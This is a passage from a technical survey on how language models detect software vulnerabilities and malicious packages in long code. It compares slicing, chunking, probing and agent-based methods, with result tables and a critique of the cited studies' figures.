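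A model's written explanation can't replace these tests. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* found that models often contradict themselves in their reasoning even when they reach the right verdict. Of the 1,468 functions that all six models judged, 103 were safe but wrongly flagged by every model, and an automated audit found a reasoning error in 98% of these cases. The paper attributes the errors to models flagging code that merely resembles a vulnerability and inventing the steps needed to justify the verdict.

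### Scores instead of verdicts

A classifier that misses most flaws in long code may still score the flawed functions higher than the safe ones. This can't be seen from the verdicts, which record only whether each score is above or below the threshold. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the functions, so calculating it separately for each length group shows whether the scores have shifted or the classifier has lost information that distinguishes flawed functions from safe ones.

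If the logit margins of vulnerable and safe code both follow normal distributions with a variance of 1, and their means are *d* apart, then

AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. In the invented example used to explain label collapse, the means for short code were 2.5 apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.96. A shift of all scores toward "safe" leaves it at 0.96, but when the gap also narrows to 0.5, it falls to 0.64.

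Researchers need to compute AUROC separately within each length group, because a length shortcut can inflate it when all lengths are pooled. They can also choose the best threshold for each group on one set of functions and test it on another. If that restores accuracy on long code, the model's scores still contained the information needed to classify it, and only the threshold was wrong.

The scores must come from the same point in the model's output as the verdict. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's tests, Qwen3-14B's written verdicts, given after reasoning, ranked 57% of fix pairs correctly, while its "yes" and "no" scores immediately after the question ranked 45% correctly. A researcher who used the immediate scores to explain the written verdicts would be studying a different classifier. If a commercial model's scores aren't available, the share of repeated answers that say "vulnerable" is a rough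 substitute, though three answers allow only four values.

### What a linear probe can show

If a model's scores no longer separate vulnerable from safe code, its internal activations may still contain the information needed to tell them apart. A linear probe can test for this. Cichoń and Dmitruk's probe used the model's activations averaged over all tokens of a function. They trained and tested it on different projects, so it could not succeed just by recognising a project.

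For six models, the probe ranked 81 to 82% of the 1,000 pairs correctly, compared with 50 to 57% for the written verdicts. This gap may overstate the models' unused knowledge, because always calling the shorter version vulnerable ranked 91% correctly. A classifier based on word frequencies reached 73%. The probe's advantage was clearest when the two versions were nearly equal in length. When the lengths differed by more than 20%, the probe and the word-frequency classifier both ranked about 85% correctly.

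Probe results are also little help in judging which model is the better classifier. For each of the 67 models, the best probe ranked between 76% and 83% of pairs correctly, even though some models flagged almost nothing and others flagged everything.

A successful probe shows that a simple formula can extract something related to the label, but not that the model uses this information. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) calls the success of its probes proof that a model's internal states contain richer information than its output. But a probe learns from labelled examples that a prompted model never receives, so part of its advantage may come from that training. Cichoń and Dmitruk are more careful, noting that they did not test whether changing the model's activity along the probe's direction would change the verdict, and that they did not try the same probe on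 an untrained network. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* does alter internal states, but to make a model write safer code, which is a different task.

A failed probe is just as hard to interpret. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, a small nonlinear probe labelled single functions no better than the linear probe, with an AUROC of 0.635 to 0.644. The information may be missing, or it may take a more complex method to extract. Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested an "activation oracle", a language model adapted to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It ranked only 43 to 52% of the same pairs correctly, so its failure can't mean that the activity contained nothing useful. The oracle read the activity of only 50 tokens, though, while the probe used an average over the function.

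That average could also make the probe fail on long code even if the model had kept all the information about the flaw. If a flaw changes the internal numbers of *k* tokens in a function of *n*, averaging multiplies the change by *k*/*n*. Ten affected tokens make up 5% of the average in a 200-token function and 0.25% in a 4,000-token one. The real decline may be less steep because attention spreads information to other tokens. A probe that reads only the last token before the verdict would avoid the averaging and test whether the information reaches the point where the model answers.

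To diagnose an effect of length, researchers would train such a probe on functions of all lengths, with equal shares of vulnerable and safe code in each length group. They would then compare the probe's AUROC with that of the model's own scores in each group. If only the model's AUROC falls on long code, the model probably fails to use information it still has. If both fall, the model may have lost the information, but the probe may also have become worse at reading it.

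## Slicing and pruning the input

Chen and colleagues raised their guardrails' recall by 22 points by masking everything except the unsafe passage and the wording of the prompt. They knew which passage to keep because they had planted it. In unfamiliar code, nobody knows beforehand which lines matter, so a tool has to choose them. The most common method is program slicing, which starts from one statement and keeps the code that can affect that statement or that the statement can affect.

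### How a slicer chooses lines

The following Java function handles a request to a website. It is adapted from an example by Mächtle and colleagues.

```java
void doGet(HttpServletRequest request) {
    String name;
    if (request.getParameter("name") != null) {
        name = request.getParameter("name");
    } else {
        name = "guest";
    }
    Log.debug("Updating database");
    DB.executeUpdate("DELETE FROM carts WHERE owner='" + name + "'");
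}
```

The slicer needs a starting statement. Line 9 is a natural choice because it sends a command to the database, and an attacker who controls `name` can add commands to it. Security researchers call such a statement a sink. A place where outside data enters the program, such as `getParameter`, is a source.

The slicer then links each statement to the ones it depends on. Line 9 uses `name`, which line 4 or line 6 sets, so it has a data dependence on both. Lines 4 and 6 have a control dependence on line 3, whose condition decides which of them runs. Lines 3 and 4 read `request`, which comes from line 1.

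Finally, the slicer follows these links backward from line 9 and keeps every statement it reaches: lines 4 and 6, then 3, then 1. It also keeps the declaration in line 2 and the brackets, so that the result still reads as code. It drops line 8, because logging a message doesn't change `name` or affect whether line 9 runs. If *u* ⇝ *v* means that a chain of dependences leads from statement *u* to statement *v*, the backward slice from *v* is the set of all *u* with *u* ⇝ *v*, and the forward slice is the set of all *u* with *v* ⇝ *u*.

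Both kinds of dependence matter in the repaired version of `read_name`. Data dependences lead from `memcpy` to the message and to the line that sets `name_len`. The two added checks set no variable and are linked to `memcpy` only because they determine whether it runs. A slicer that followed only data dependences would delete both checks and produce the same slice for the flawed and repaired versions, so no classifier could then tell them apart.

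### One execution path at a time

An ordinary slice of `doGet` still mixes the dangerous case, in which the user supplies a name, with the safe one, in which the program uses "guest". Mächtle and colleagues' Trace Gadgets separate them. Their tool follows each path from a source to a sink, slices it, and writes the result as a separate function. For `doGet`, it would produce one function that passes the user's text to the database and another that passes only "guest".

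Splitting by path can produce too many pieces, since each additional branch can double the count. The tool limits this by splitting only where an `if` has an `else`. An `if` without one stays whole, so ten such statements in a row give one piece instead of 1,024. The tool also copies the code of called functions into the function that calls them, removes redundant computations, and standardises variable names and style. If the classifier flags any piece, the whole request handler counts as vulnerable.

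On Juliet, a collection of artificial test programs, the median input was 178 tokens for whole functions, 165 for ordinary slices and 118 for Trace Gadgets. The median for the new format was therefore 34% shorter than for whole functions and 28% shorter than for ordinary slices. The researchers then used GPT-4o and VulDeePecker, an early neural network built to classify slices, to compare error rates on the SQL injection cases of the OWASP Benchmark.

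| Classifier and input | Recall | False positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker, ordinary slices | 96% | 93% | 3 points |
| VulDeePecker, Trace Gadgets | 84% | 68% | 16 points |
| GPT-4o, whole functions | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| GPT-4o, ordinary slices | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| GPT-4o, Trace Gadgets | 95% | 62% | 33 points |

Mächtle and colleagues report that the false positive rate fell, in relative terms, by 29% for VulDeePecker and 38% for GPT-4o, though the rounded rates in the table give 27% for VulDeePecker. GPT-4o showed label collapse on short inputs, flagging every case when given whole functions or ordinary slices.

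Saving about 60 tokens is very unlikely to have changed GPT-4o's behaviour, since the same model kept nearly all its accuracy when the researchers surrounded short functions with thousands of tokens of other code. A better explanation, which the researchers offer, is that many safe cases in the OWASP Benchmark contain dangerous-looking code that user input can never reach. GPT-4o may miss this, but the tool that builds the gadgets has to check whether input reaches the code before it can output a path, so part of the classification is already done when the model gets the code.

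The tool can also get a path wrong. It ignores exception-handling code and can't process a path on which the program raises an exception, even though Java programs often reject bad input that way. When the researchers ran 1,000 Juliet programs and their gadgets, the outputs matched in 937 cases. On software from public repositories, the tool produced gadgets for 89.4% of request handlers.

### Following data through a package

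Whole packages contain far more code that can be removed. Nguyen and colleagues built a slicer for npm packages that uses taint analysis, which tracks data from sources to sinks. They listed 256 JavaScript functions that malicious packages tend to use. For example, a function that reads environment variables is a source, one that runs a system command is a sink, and file and network functions can be either. The slicer keeps the statements through which data flows from a source to a sink.

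DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small open model, scored each slice from 0 to 1 for malicious behaviour. Each package received the score of its highest-scoring slice, and a score of 0.8 or more meant "malicious". The researchers compared this method with two baselines. One split the full source into 500-token segments. The other, which they call static slicing, traced backward from each sink through every statement that could run before it, whether or not data flowed between them.

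| Input | Mean tokens per package | Median tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500-token segments | 162,920 | 3,594 | 87.1% | 55.5% | 67.8 |
| Static slices | 379 | 358 | 96.0% | 60.5% | 74.2 |
| Taint-based slices | 403 | 228 | 96.2% | 72.9% | 83.3 |

Taint-based slicing cut the mean input size by 99.75% and the median by 93.7%. It kept 73.7% of the lines that mention a listed function in malicious packages, compared with 9.4% in benign ones. Static slicing kept about the same share in malicious packages (73.4%) but more in benign ones (15.9%).

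The reported accuracy of 87.04% for taint-based slices and 75.41% for segments is inconsistent with the precision and recall in the table. With 1,453 malicious and 1,084 benign packages, those values imply an accuracy of about 83% for taint-based slices, 76% for static slices and 70% for segments, so taint-based slicing is still the most accurate of the three.

The two slicing methods passed similar amounts of code to the model, yet recall differed by 12 points, so which lines are kept must matter, not just how many. The comparison with segments tests whether keeping connected code together matters. It doesn't test long inputs, because the model never received more than 500 tokens of source at a time.

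The method's main weakness is that the slicer often produces no slice. This happened for 44% of the malicious packages and 67% of the benign ones, and Nguyen and colleagues left these out of the test. Some packages assemble their commands while running or hide them in encoded text, so the slicer can't recognise the sink. JavaScript code also often passes work to functions that run later, which breaks the chains the slicer follows, and some packages exceeded the three-minute limit. If a registry treated every package without a slice as harmless, recall would be about 41% across all 2,600 malicious packages, compared with 72.9% in the test. The researchers recommend running such packages under observation in a sandbox or decoding them first.

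*MALTOTAL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to five programming languages. Its system, MalTotal, looks for calls to 2,147 built-in functions that malicious code commonly uses. It also uses a language model to find functions from outside libraries that do similar things, which added another 694. It slices backward from each call, merges slices that overlap heavily, and passes the result to the model DeepSeek-V3.

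To measure what slicing contributes, the researchers also gave the model each suspicious file whole.

| Language | Precision, whole files | Precision, slices | Recall, whole files | Recall, slices | F1, whole files | F1, slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 96.6 | 95.7 | 91.2 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 96.3 |
| JavaScript | 93.1 | 93.3 | 86.9 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 91.0 |
| Go | 95.8 | 95.9 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 90.1 | 91.5 |
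| Java | 95.5 | 97.1 | 84.0 | 88.0 | 89.4 | 92.3 |
| PHP | 98.4 | 98.5 | 88.1 | 90.2 | 93.0 | 94.2 |

Whole files lowered recall and F1 in every language. Zhao, Wang and colleagues write that whole files slightly improved precision, but their figures show this only for Python. The Python result is the most reliable because it is based on 3,188 malicious packages. In Go, Java and PHP, the differences in recall are two or three repositories each.

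The gain in accuracy is modest compared with the saving in cost. Reading the slices from 2,168 repositories cost $5.19, whereas reading every source file would have cost $86.25. When the researchers ran MalTotal on 120,000 GitHub repositories, it flagged 1,553 as malicious. Manual review confirmed 564 of these, found 502 to be harmless, and set aside 487 that were openly described as material for security testing or research.

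### Learning what to keep

All these tools start from a list of dangerous functions, which works poorly for flaws that involve no such function. In *Learning to Focus*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose the starting lines instead. Their system, FocusVul, learns from the lines that developers changed in past security fixes. A small model based on CodeBERT reads a function in overlapping segments and predicts which lines resemble the changed lines. FocusVul then slices forward and backward from the predicted lines, adds neighbouring statements that run together with them, and restores the original order. When the model predicts no lines, FocusVul falls back on a list of risky functions and patterns.

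The researchers fine-tuned four classifiers on PrimeVul, using whole functions, slices that started from the fixed list, or slices that started from the learned predictions. The table shows F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Classifier | Whole functions | Fixed list | Learned lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 18.4 | 23.2 | 40.3 |
| CodeT5 | 20.8 | 22.2 | 41.6 |
| StarCoder2 | 8.1 | 15.0 | 23.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 34.8 |

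The fixed list raised F1 by 1 to 7 points, and the learned lines added another 9 to 22. Accuracy on fix pairs also improved, which a higher flag rate could not have caused. CodeT5 got 28.3% of pairs right and reversed 1.8%, up from 1.4% and 1.2% when it read whole functions.

Little of this gain can come from shorter input. With at most 512 tokens counted per function, FocusVul shortened the test inputs by 18.6%, compared with 8.5% for the fixed list. Some of the gain comes from less truncation, since the share of vulnerability-related tokens that fit within the limit rose from 62.3% to 72.6%.

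Most of it probably comes from the line-selecting model, which was trained on thousands of known vulnerabilities and is in effect a second detector. Its choices may also reveal the label. It learned to pick the lines that fixes had changed, and ordinary safe functions have none. A slice built around predicted lines may therefore look different from one built on the fallback list, and the classifier could learn to recognise the difference. Zheng and colleagues found that training on slices around the true changed lines but testing on slices from the fixed list gave even lower scores than using whole functions. They attribute this to the mismatch between training and testing. The result suggests that the classifiers had adapted to how the slices were made.

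Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models*, explicitly used a second detector. They represented each Python package as a graph, with modules, classes and functions as nodes and calls and other dependences as links. A language model listed suspicious behaviours, partly from a sample of the training packages, and each node records which of these behaviours its code matches. They then trained a small neural network to classify the graphs as malicious or benign, using labels for whole packages but not for individual lines.

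To find the code behind a "malicious" verdict, the researchers give every node and link a weight between 0 and 1, multiply the graph by these weights, and run the network again. If *p* is the probability of "malicious" that the network now returns, they adjust the weights to minimise

−ln *p* + *λ*₁ · (sum of the weights) + *λ*₂ · (average entropy of the link weights).

The first term favours keeping the code that makes the package look malicious, the second favours keeping little code, and the third pushes the link weights toward 0 or 1. GPT-4o then receives the code around the 20 links with the highest weights.

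On the researchers' own collection of packages, GPT-4o alone had an accuracy of 90.4%, the neural network alone 92.2%, and the two combined 95.6%. The network did better than GPT-4o even though it relied on the list of behaviours that a language model had written. Combining them improved accuracy further, so the two make partly different mistakes.

### Checking warnings from other tools

Developers often run static analysers, programs that search source code for fixed patterns and print a warning for each match. Many of the warnings are wrong, so researchers have tried using language models to sort them. Each warning already gives the line and the suspected problem, so the model only has to confirm or reject it.

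In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) labelled such warnings by hand and found that the code needed to judge a warning depends on the rule that produced it. A warning about a missing comment requires only the line itself, while one about an object that reaches too far into other objects may require lines scattered through the file. They therefore assigned each rule one of seven ways to cut the code, ranging from keeping only the single line to keeping everything linked to it by data. Two authors checked a tenth of the slices and found none that lacked necessary code.

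They tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open model on four sets of warnings about Java code. The best model's F1 for recognising false warnings ranged from 0.52 to 0.96, depending on the set. That range is hard to interpret because the share of false warnings varied from 14.8% to 70.5% across the sets. Labelling every warning false would give an F1 of 0.26 at the lowest share and 0.83 at the highest. Many of the rules behind the warnings also concern style rather than security.

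Deshapriya and colleagues find the same problem in earlier work. LLM4FPM, a tool that extracts precise slices across files, reached an F1 of 98.9% for recognising real warnings in Juliet. About 85% of the Juliet warnings were real, so accepting every warning would have given an F1 of about 92%. On real-world projects, the tool rejected 37 of 43 warnings that experts had confirmed as false. The sample contained no confirmed real warnings, so the test can't show whether the tool would also reject real ones.

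High scores on this task are weak evidence that a model can find flaws in a long file, because the analyser has already done the searching. Any flaw the analyser missed never reaches the model.

### Fewer tokens or better-chosen ones

Slicing shortens the input and also directs the model to particular code. To separate these effects, researchers could leave the file whole and mark the line the slice starts from, which keeps the hint without shortening the input. They could also pad the slice with inert text to the length of the original file. The comparisons described so far include neither condition, so they can't show exactly how much of the gain comes from each effect. Some do vary the amount of code while using the same method to choose it.

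Gao and colleagues varied how many of the highest-weighted links they passed to GPT-4o.

| Links kept | Tokens for a large package | Accuracy | Recall | Benign packages cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 435 | 93.0% | 94.2% | 92.0% |
| 20 | 640 | 95.6% | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| 30 | 810 | 95.2% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| 50 | 1,131 | 94.9% | 96.0% | 94.0% |

The shortest input gave the worst accuracy. Going from 20 links to 50 increased the token count by 77% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points because of a few more false alarms. In this range, including the right code matters more than keeping the input short.

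The range is narrow, however, and shorter input may help more when it replaces a whole large package. On the largest packages in the collection, GPT-4o's recall was 67.3% when it read the code directly and 87.2% with the selected parts. On medium and small packages, recall was above 97% either way. Long input could explain this pattern, but it would also appear if hints are most useful on large packages. Llama 3's recall on large packages rose even more, from 16.7% to 94.4%. But its accuracy without selection was only 12.3%, far below chance, so it was probably failing to give usable answers for many of the packages.

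Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested variants of MalTotal's slicer on 500 samples. The standard version follows call chains to a depth of three and includes the full body of each function it finds.

| Version of the slicer | Average tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9,613 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 94.2 |
| Call depth of 1 | 7,444 | 93.5 | 88.7 | 91.0 |
| Call depth of 5 | 11,158 | 95.0 | 90.1 | 92.0 |
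| No data dependences | 8,395 | 94.3 | 86.5 | 90.2 |
| No control dependences | 9,423 | 94.5 | 90.9 | 92.7 |
| No call chains | 4,747 | 92.7 | 86.4 | 89.4 |
| Only the sliced lines, not whole functions | 4,032 | 88.9 | 84.2 | 86.5 |

Keeping only the sliced lines removed more than half of the tokens and gave the lowest precision and recall of any version. If shorter input were enough to improve results, this version should have done best. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model needs the surrounding variable settings, loop conditions and comments. A complete slice would already include any settings and conditions that affect the call, so the slicer may also have missed some of them.

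Deepening the call chain was the only change that both lengthened the input and worsened the results. Going from a depth of three to five increased the token count by 16% and lowered recall by 3 points, which is at most about 15 of the 500 samples. The added functions are also farther from the suspicious call, so the loss could be due to distraction or to length.

For the other methods, most of the benefit seems to come from the hint. FocusVul's inputs were less than a fifth shorter than whole functions, and Trace Gadgets saved about 60 tokens. In the npm study, two kinds of slice of similar size gave very different recall. MalTotal's comparison of slices with whole files is the best evidence that removing code may itself help, because both versions used the list of suspicious functions to choose files. But the slices also point to particular calls within a file, so the hint may still explain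 some of the benefit.

### When the cut removes the evidence

A function on its own is already a heavily pruned input. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* shows how this can cause an error, with the recorded flaw CVE-2017-7875 as its example. The function assembled a message from pieces of up to 12 characters and kept the total length in a variable that can't hold numbers above 65,535. For a longer message, the count wrapped around to a small number, the program reserved too little memory, and the next piece overwrote whatever lay beyond the reserved memory. The fix was to give the variable a larger type.

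GPT-4o received the repaired function alone and classified it as vulnerable. Its stated reason was that `erealloc`, the routine that reserves the memory, might fail and return nothing, and the program would then lose track of the memory it already had. The standard `realloc` can cause this problem, but this project's `erealloc` calls `eprintf` when it fails, and `eprintf` ends the program. The repaired function doesn't show this. A slicer that followed calls only one level down would include `erealloc` but omit the line in `eprintf` that ends the program.

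The same study tested 13 models on 400 fix pairs, with and without such context. Across the full collection of 2,000 pairs, functions averaged 1,574 tokens and the added context averaged 13,249, making the input about nine times as long. Without context, nearly all models had a precision of 0.50 to 0.55, close to guessing. With context, the two largest models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, came close to 0.8. DeepSeek-R1 got 37% of pairs right, and its accuracy was 67%.

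These figures overstate what context alone achieves. The prompts with context also marked the statements connected to the known flaw and told the model to look only there. The researchers also changed the scoring. If a model flagged a repaired function for a reason other than the original flaw, they told it to disregard that reason and asked again, up to four times. Both changes reduce false alarms regardless of what the added code contains, and nobody could mark the relevant statements in code whose flaws are still unknown. Recall with context remained below 0.5. More context can also make a model miss flaws, as GPT-4.1 Mini did when Lira and colleagues added the functions that the code called.

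A slicer cannot add some of the missing evidence because no code contains it. When GPT-4o received the flawed version with the definitions of `erealloc` and `eprintf`, it correctly answered "vulnerable", but for the wrong reason. Its explanation was that the function reads 12 characters without checking that the message is that long. The program assumes that every message has at least 12 characters, but this assumption appears nowhere in the code.

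## Splitting the code into pieces

Chunking cuts the code into pieces and has the classifier label each one separately, so the classifier processes every line but never receives a long input. Unlike slicing, it doesn't require selecting the relevant lines first. The usual rule for combining the labels is to flag the whole file if any piece is flagged, since one flaw is enough to make a file vulnerable.

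### How false alarms add up

Suppose a classifier flags a harmless piece with probability *f*, and its errors on different pieces are independent. It clears all *k* pieces of a safe file with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*, so it flags the file with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If each piece has a 5% false alarm rate and errors are independent, a file split into 20 pieces has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep the rate for the whole file at 5%, the rate per piece would have to fall to 0.26%.

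The classifier fails to flag a file with one flawed piece only if it misses that piece and also clears the other *k* − 1. If *r* is the recall on flawed pieces, the classifier flags such a file with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*)^(*k*−1). The table uses *r* = 60% and *f* = 5%.

| Pieces | Safe files flagged | Flawed files flagged | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% | 55 |
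| 5 | 23% | 67% | 45 |
| 20 | 64% | 85% | 21 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 99.8% | 0.3 |

Recall for whole files rises because the classifier raises false alarms on harmless pieces of flawed files. It gets no better at recognising the flaw. The difference between the shares of flawed and safe files flagged is (*r* − *f*)(1 − *f*)^(*k*−1), which shrinks with every added piece. A classifier that read the whole file at once, with 30% recall and a 5% false positive rate, would do slightly better than 20 pieces do here. Requiring two flagged pieces instead of one lowers the share of safe files flagged to 26%, but it also lowers the share of flawed files flagged to 47%, so the difference is still 21 points.

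Errors on pieces of the same file are unlikely to be independent, because the pieces share a coding style and call the same functions. Suppose the classifier flags 41% of harmless pieces in one file out of ten and 1% in the others, for an average of 5%. With 20 pieces per file, it flags 26% of safe files, compared with 64% if errors were independent, because many of the false alarms fall in the same files. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* reports that CodeQL, a conventional analyser, issued 6,345 warnings about the multimedia project gpac, and that 4,827 of them came from one convention: code that calls certain functions doesn't check for a null pointer, because those functions never return one. Misses can be correlated too. If a project wraps a dangerous operation in a function with a harmless name, a classifier may miss every piece that uses it.

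### A measured case from text

Chen and colleagues tested chunking on six of their guardrails, which are classifiers that detect harmful text, and measured how false alarms grew with the number of pieces. The last column shows what the formula predicts if every piece has the false alarm rate implied by the first row.

| Pieces of 64 words | Safe inputs flagged | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|
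| 4 | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| 16 | 30.8% | 62.6% |
| 64 | 44.3% | 98.0% |
| 256 | 64.2% | 100% |
| 512 | 75.5% | 100% |

The formula fails partly because the pieces are not alike. Each safe input contained one benchmark passage amid pre-screened Wikipedia text, and a guardrail could easily mistake that passage for a harmful one. The figures are also averages over six guardrails, which may have different false alarm rates. Even so, the most finely divided inputs set off an alarm three times out of four. For the same number of pieces, larger pieces led to fewer false alarms. With 64 pieces, the false alarm rate was 44.3% for pieces of 64 words, 39.1% for 256 words and 34.9% for 512 words.

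The system that Chen and colleagues recommend limits this growth. It first classifies the whole text and keeps the verdict if it is "unsafe". Otherwise it splits the text, using the piece size that worked best on development data for that length and kind of text, or leaves it whole if splitting didn't help on that data. On the main test set, average F1 rose from 64.9 to 82.0, while the false positive rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. Recall, inferred from the reported precision, rose from roughly 53% to 84%. Most of the gain came on long inputs. At 32,768 words, F1 rose from 40.2 to 79.4, but at 256 words every fixed piece size did slightly worse than no splitting.

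Across five test sets, the average gain was 21.8 points. Two of the sets contained only unsafe inputs, where extra flagging can't lower the score, but the gains on the other three were similar. The gain varied much more between guardrails than between test sets. Two guardrails gained about 40 points, and PolyGuard, which already performed well on long inputs, gained nothing. The system processed 1.44 times as many tokens as a single reading for 256-word inputs and 2.94 times as many for 32,768-word inputs. At the longer length, reading the text a second time accounts for a doubling, and repeating the instructions with every piece probably accounts for most of the rest.

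When the filler was source code, F1 rose from 67.9 to 80.0. But the target passage was still prose, which makes sense on its own more often than a piece of a program does.

### Pieces of source files

Sovrano and colleagues split their 794 vulnerable web-application files into blocks of at most 500, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,500 characters, without splitting any line. For each model and type of flaw, they reported the block size with the highest recall. Recall was on average over 37% higher than with whole files, a gain of about 12 percentage points. The whole-file figures in the table are calculated from the reported gains.

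| Model | Flaw | Recall, whole files | Recall, best pieces | Best size in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Path traversal | 60.0% | 65.7% | 6,500 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | SQL injection | 46.6% | 63.0% | 500 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Cross-site scripting | 24.3% | 40.4% | 500 |
| GPT-3.5 | Path traversal | 40.4% | 53.3% | 1,500 |
| GPT-3.5 | SQL injection | 46.9% | 63.6% | 500 |
| GPT-3.5 | Cross-site scripting | 19.2% | 37.6% | 500 |
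| Mixtral 8x22B | Path traversal | 47.6% | 55.2% | 3,000 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | SQL injection | 43.2% | 65.7% | 500 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Cross-site scripting | 23.6% | 42.8% | 500 |

For cross-site scripting, five of the six models did best with 500-character pieces, about half a typical function. For path traversal, the best size ranged from 500 to 6,500 characters. So no single size would suit a tool that detects several kinds of flaw.

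These gains probably overstate the benefit of short input. The researchers picked the best of four chunk sizes on the same files they used to measure recall, which favours sizes that did well by luck. Splitting also gives a model more guesses. A model given a file in 13 pieces can name a suspect line in each, so even random guessing would find the flaw more often. The extra guesses may explain how chunking counteracts the tendency to miss flaws near the end of a file, even if the model analyses short code no better.

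Splitting seems to have caused a great many false alarms. In the nine cases where 500-character pieces worked best, accuracy over all pieces was between 12% and 49%. Few pieces of that size contain the flaw, so the models must have flagged at least about half of the harmless ones. The median file with an SQL injection flaw splits into about 13 such pieces. If a model has an independent 50% chance of flagging each harmless piece, the any-piece rule flags 99.99% of safe files of that length. This is label collapse at the file level, even though the labels of the pieces vary. Sovrano and colleagues split only vulnerable files, so they didn't measure this rate.

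The researchers attribute most of the false positives to lost context. All six models flagged a line that inserts `user_input` into a database query, because the code that makes the input safe was in another piece. Overlapping the pieces would help only if that code were close to the flagged line. They suggest adding to each piece the definitions of the variables it uses and the steps that change them, which amounts to slicing.

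### One line at a time

Another approach gives the model the whole program but directs it to one line at a time. In *If LLMs Would Just Look*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with LOVA, a system built on the open model Llama-3.1-8B. LOVA numbers the lines and asks the model to look for flaws in the entire program, using a separate prompt for each line that tells it to "pay attention to" that line. It records how much attention the last token of the prompt gives to each line in every layer, rather than using the model's answers, and subtracts the values recorded for a prompt that highlights no line. The model therefore has to read a 200-line file 201 times. A small neural network, trained on labelled programs, then uses the differences in attention to score each line.

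| Method | Precision, functions | Recall, functions | F1, functions | Precision, files | Recall, files | F1, files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 7.8 | 43.4 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 45.1 | 4.6 |
| LOVA | 37.6 | 13.2 | 19.5 | 29.9 | 10.5 | 15.5 |

The functions averaged 60 lines and the files 230. LOVA's largest gain in F1 on C code, 5.3 times, was over a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, which scored only 2.9 on files. LOVA's gains come from precision, since it flagged far fewer lines than the plain prompt, but it missed most of the faulty ones. Its top-ranked line was faulty in 35.8% of files, compared with 5.1% for the plain prompt. Part of that advantage may come from the small network, which was trained on labelled flaws that the plain prompt did not have.

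Every program in the test contained a flaw, so the experiment measures how well LOVA locates flaws, not whether it can tell vulnerable code from safe code. To classify a file, LOVA would need a rule for combining the results for each line, and false alarms would again add up. If it wrongly flagged 1% of lines independently, a rule that flags a file when any line is flagged would flag 90% of safe 230-line files.

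### Agents that choose what to read

More recent systems also ask narrow questions, but about a function or a sensitive operation, and collect the code needed to answer them. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* tested five such tools on 222 known vulnerabilities. One tool, RepoAudit, starts where a risky value enters the program and uses a language model to follow it from function to function, through three levels of calls by default.

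Average recall was 21.1% for C and C++ and 33.8% for Java. Of the two C and C++ tools, RepoAudit found 27 of 64 flaws and the other found none. Dividing the code along the path of a value can itself cause a tool to miss flaws. RepoAudit missed some because the path was longer than three calls, and others because the model overlooked a statement on the path, such as an early return.

The researchers also ran the tools on 24 current projects and checked up to ten warnings from each tool on each project. On average, 97.0% of RepoAudit's sampled warnings were false. On the C and C++ projects, CodeQL, which uses no language model, had the lowest average false rate, at 85.3%. Some scans took more than three days. The language-model tools ran on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, so these rates are weak evidence of how tools using the models of late 2026 would perform.

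In *Antaeus*, Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues (2026) used much newer models and looked for flaws that no short piece of code can reveal. Their example comes from libvirt, a program for managing virtual machines. One of its functions changes how long libvirt waits for a reply from a virtual machine. Every line in the function is correct, but it lacks a check that rejects users with read-only access. A reader can tell that the check belongs there only by looking at similar functions elsewhere in the project.

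Antaeus, the researchers' system, first has a model rank the functions using only their signatures and the names of the functions they call. In 35 repositories, this step and a keyword filter cut 186,859 candidates to 6,112 without losing any of the known vulnerable functions. Antaeus then gives the model one function at a time, with the functions it calls directly, the constants it uses, and a summary of the project's users, protected data and entry points. The model lists the sensitive operations, states the conditions each must meet to be safe, and checks them. A function counts as flagged if any condition fails.

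The next table compares Antaeus with other ways of using Claude Opus models on the same 35 repositories, each with one known flaw. The researchers ran every method three times. The averages per run are calculated from their results for each repository.

| Method | Flaws found in at least one run | Average found per run | False positives per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antaeus, Opus 4.7 | 20 | 17.3 | 1,732 |
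| Each ranked function alone, Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7.3 | 2,009 |
| Free-roaming agent, Opus 4.7 | 5 | 2.3 | 410 |
| Same agent with the ranking, Opus 4.7 | 13 | 6.3 | 1,060 |
| Free-roaming agent, Opus 4.8 | 7 | 4.0 | 240 |
| Same agent with the ranking, Opus 4.8 | 9 | 3.7 | 598 |

Judging each function alone, which is close to chunking, kept inputs short but found fewer than half as many flaws as Antaeus, which used about 15 times as many input tokens on the same functions. Antaeus found 13 flaws without the code around each function and 11 without the project summary. For missing permission checks, at least, lack of context did more harm than added length. Armillotta and colleagues included only direct calls because they expected more code to dilute the model's attention, but they didn't test greater depth. They also never gave a model a whole file to label in one pass, so their comparison can't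 show how long an input must be before a single pass fails.

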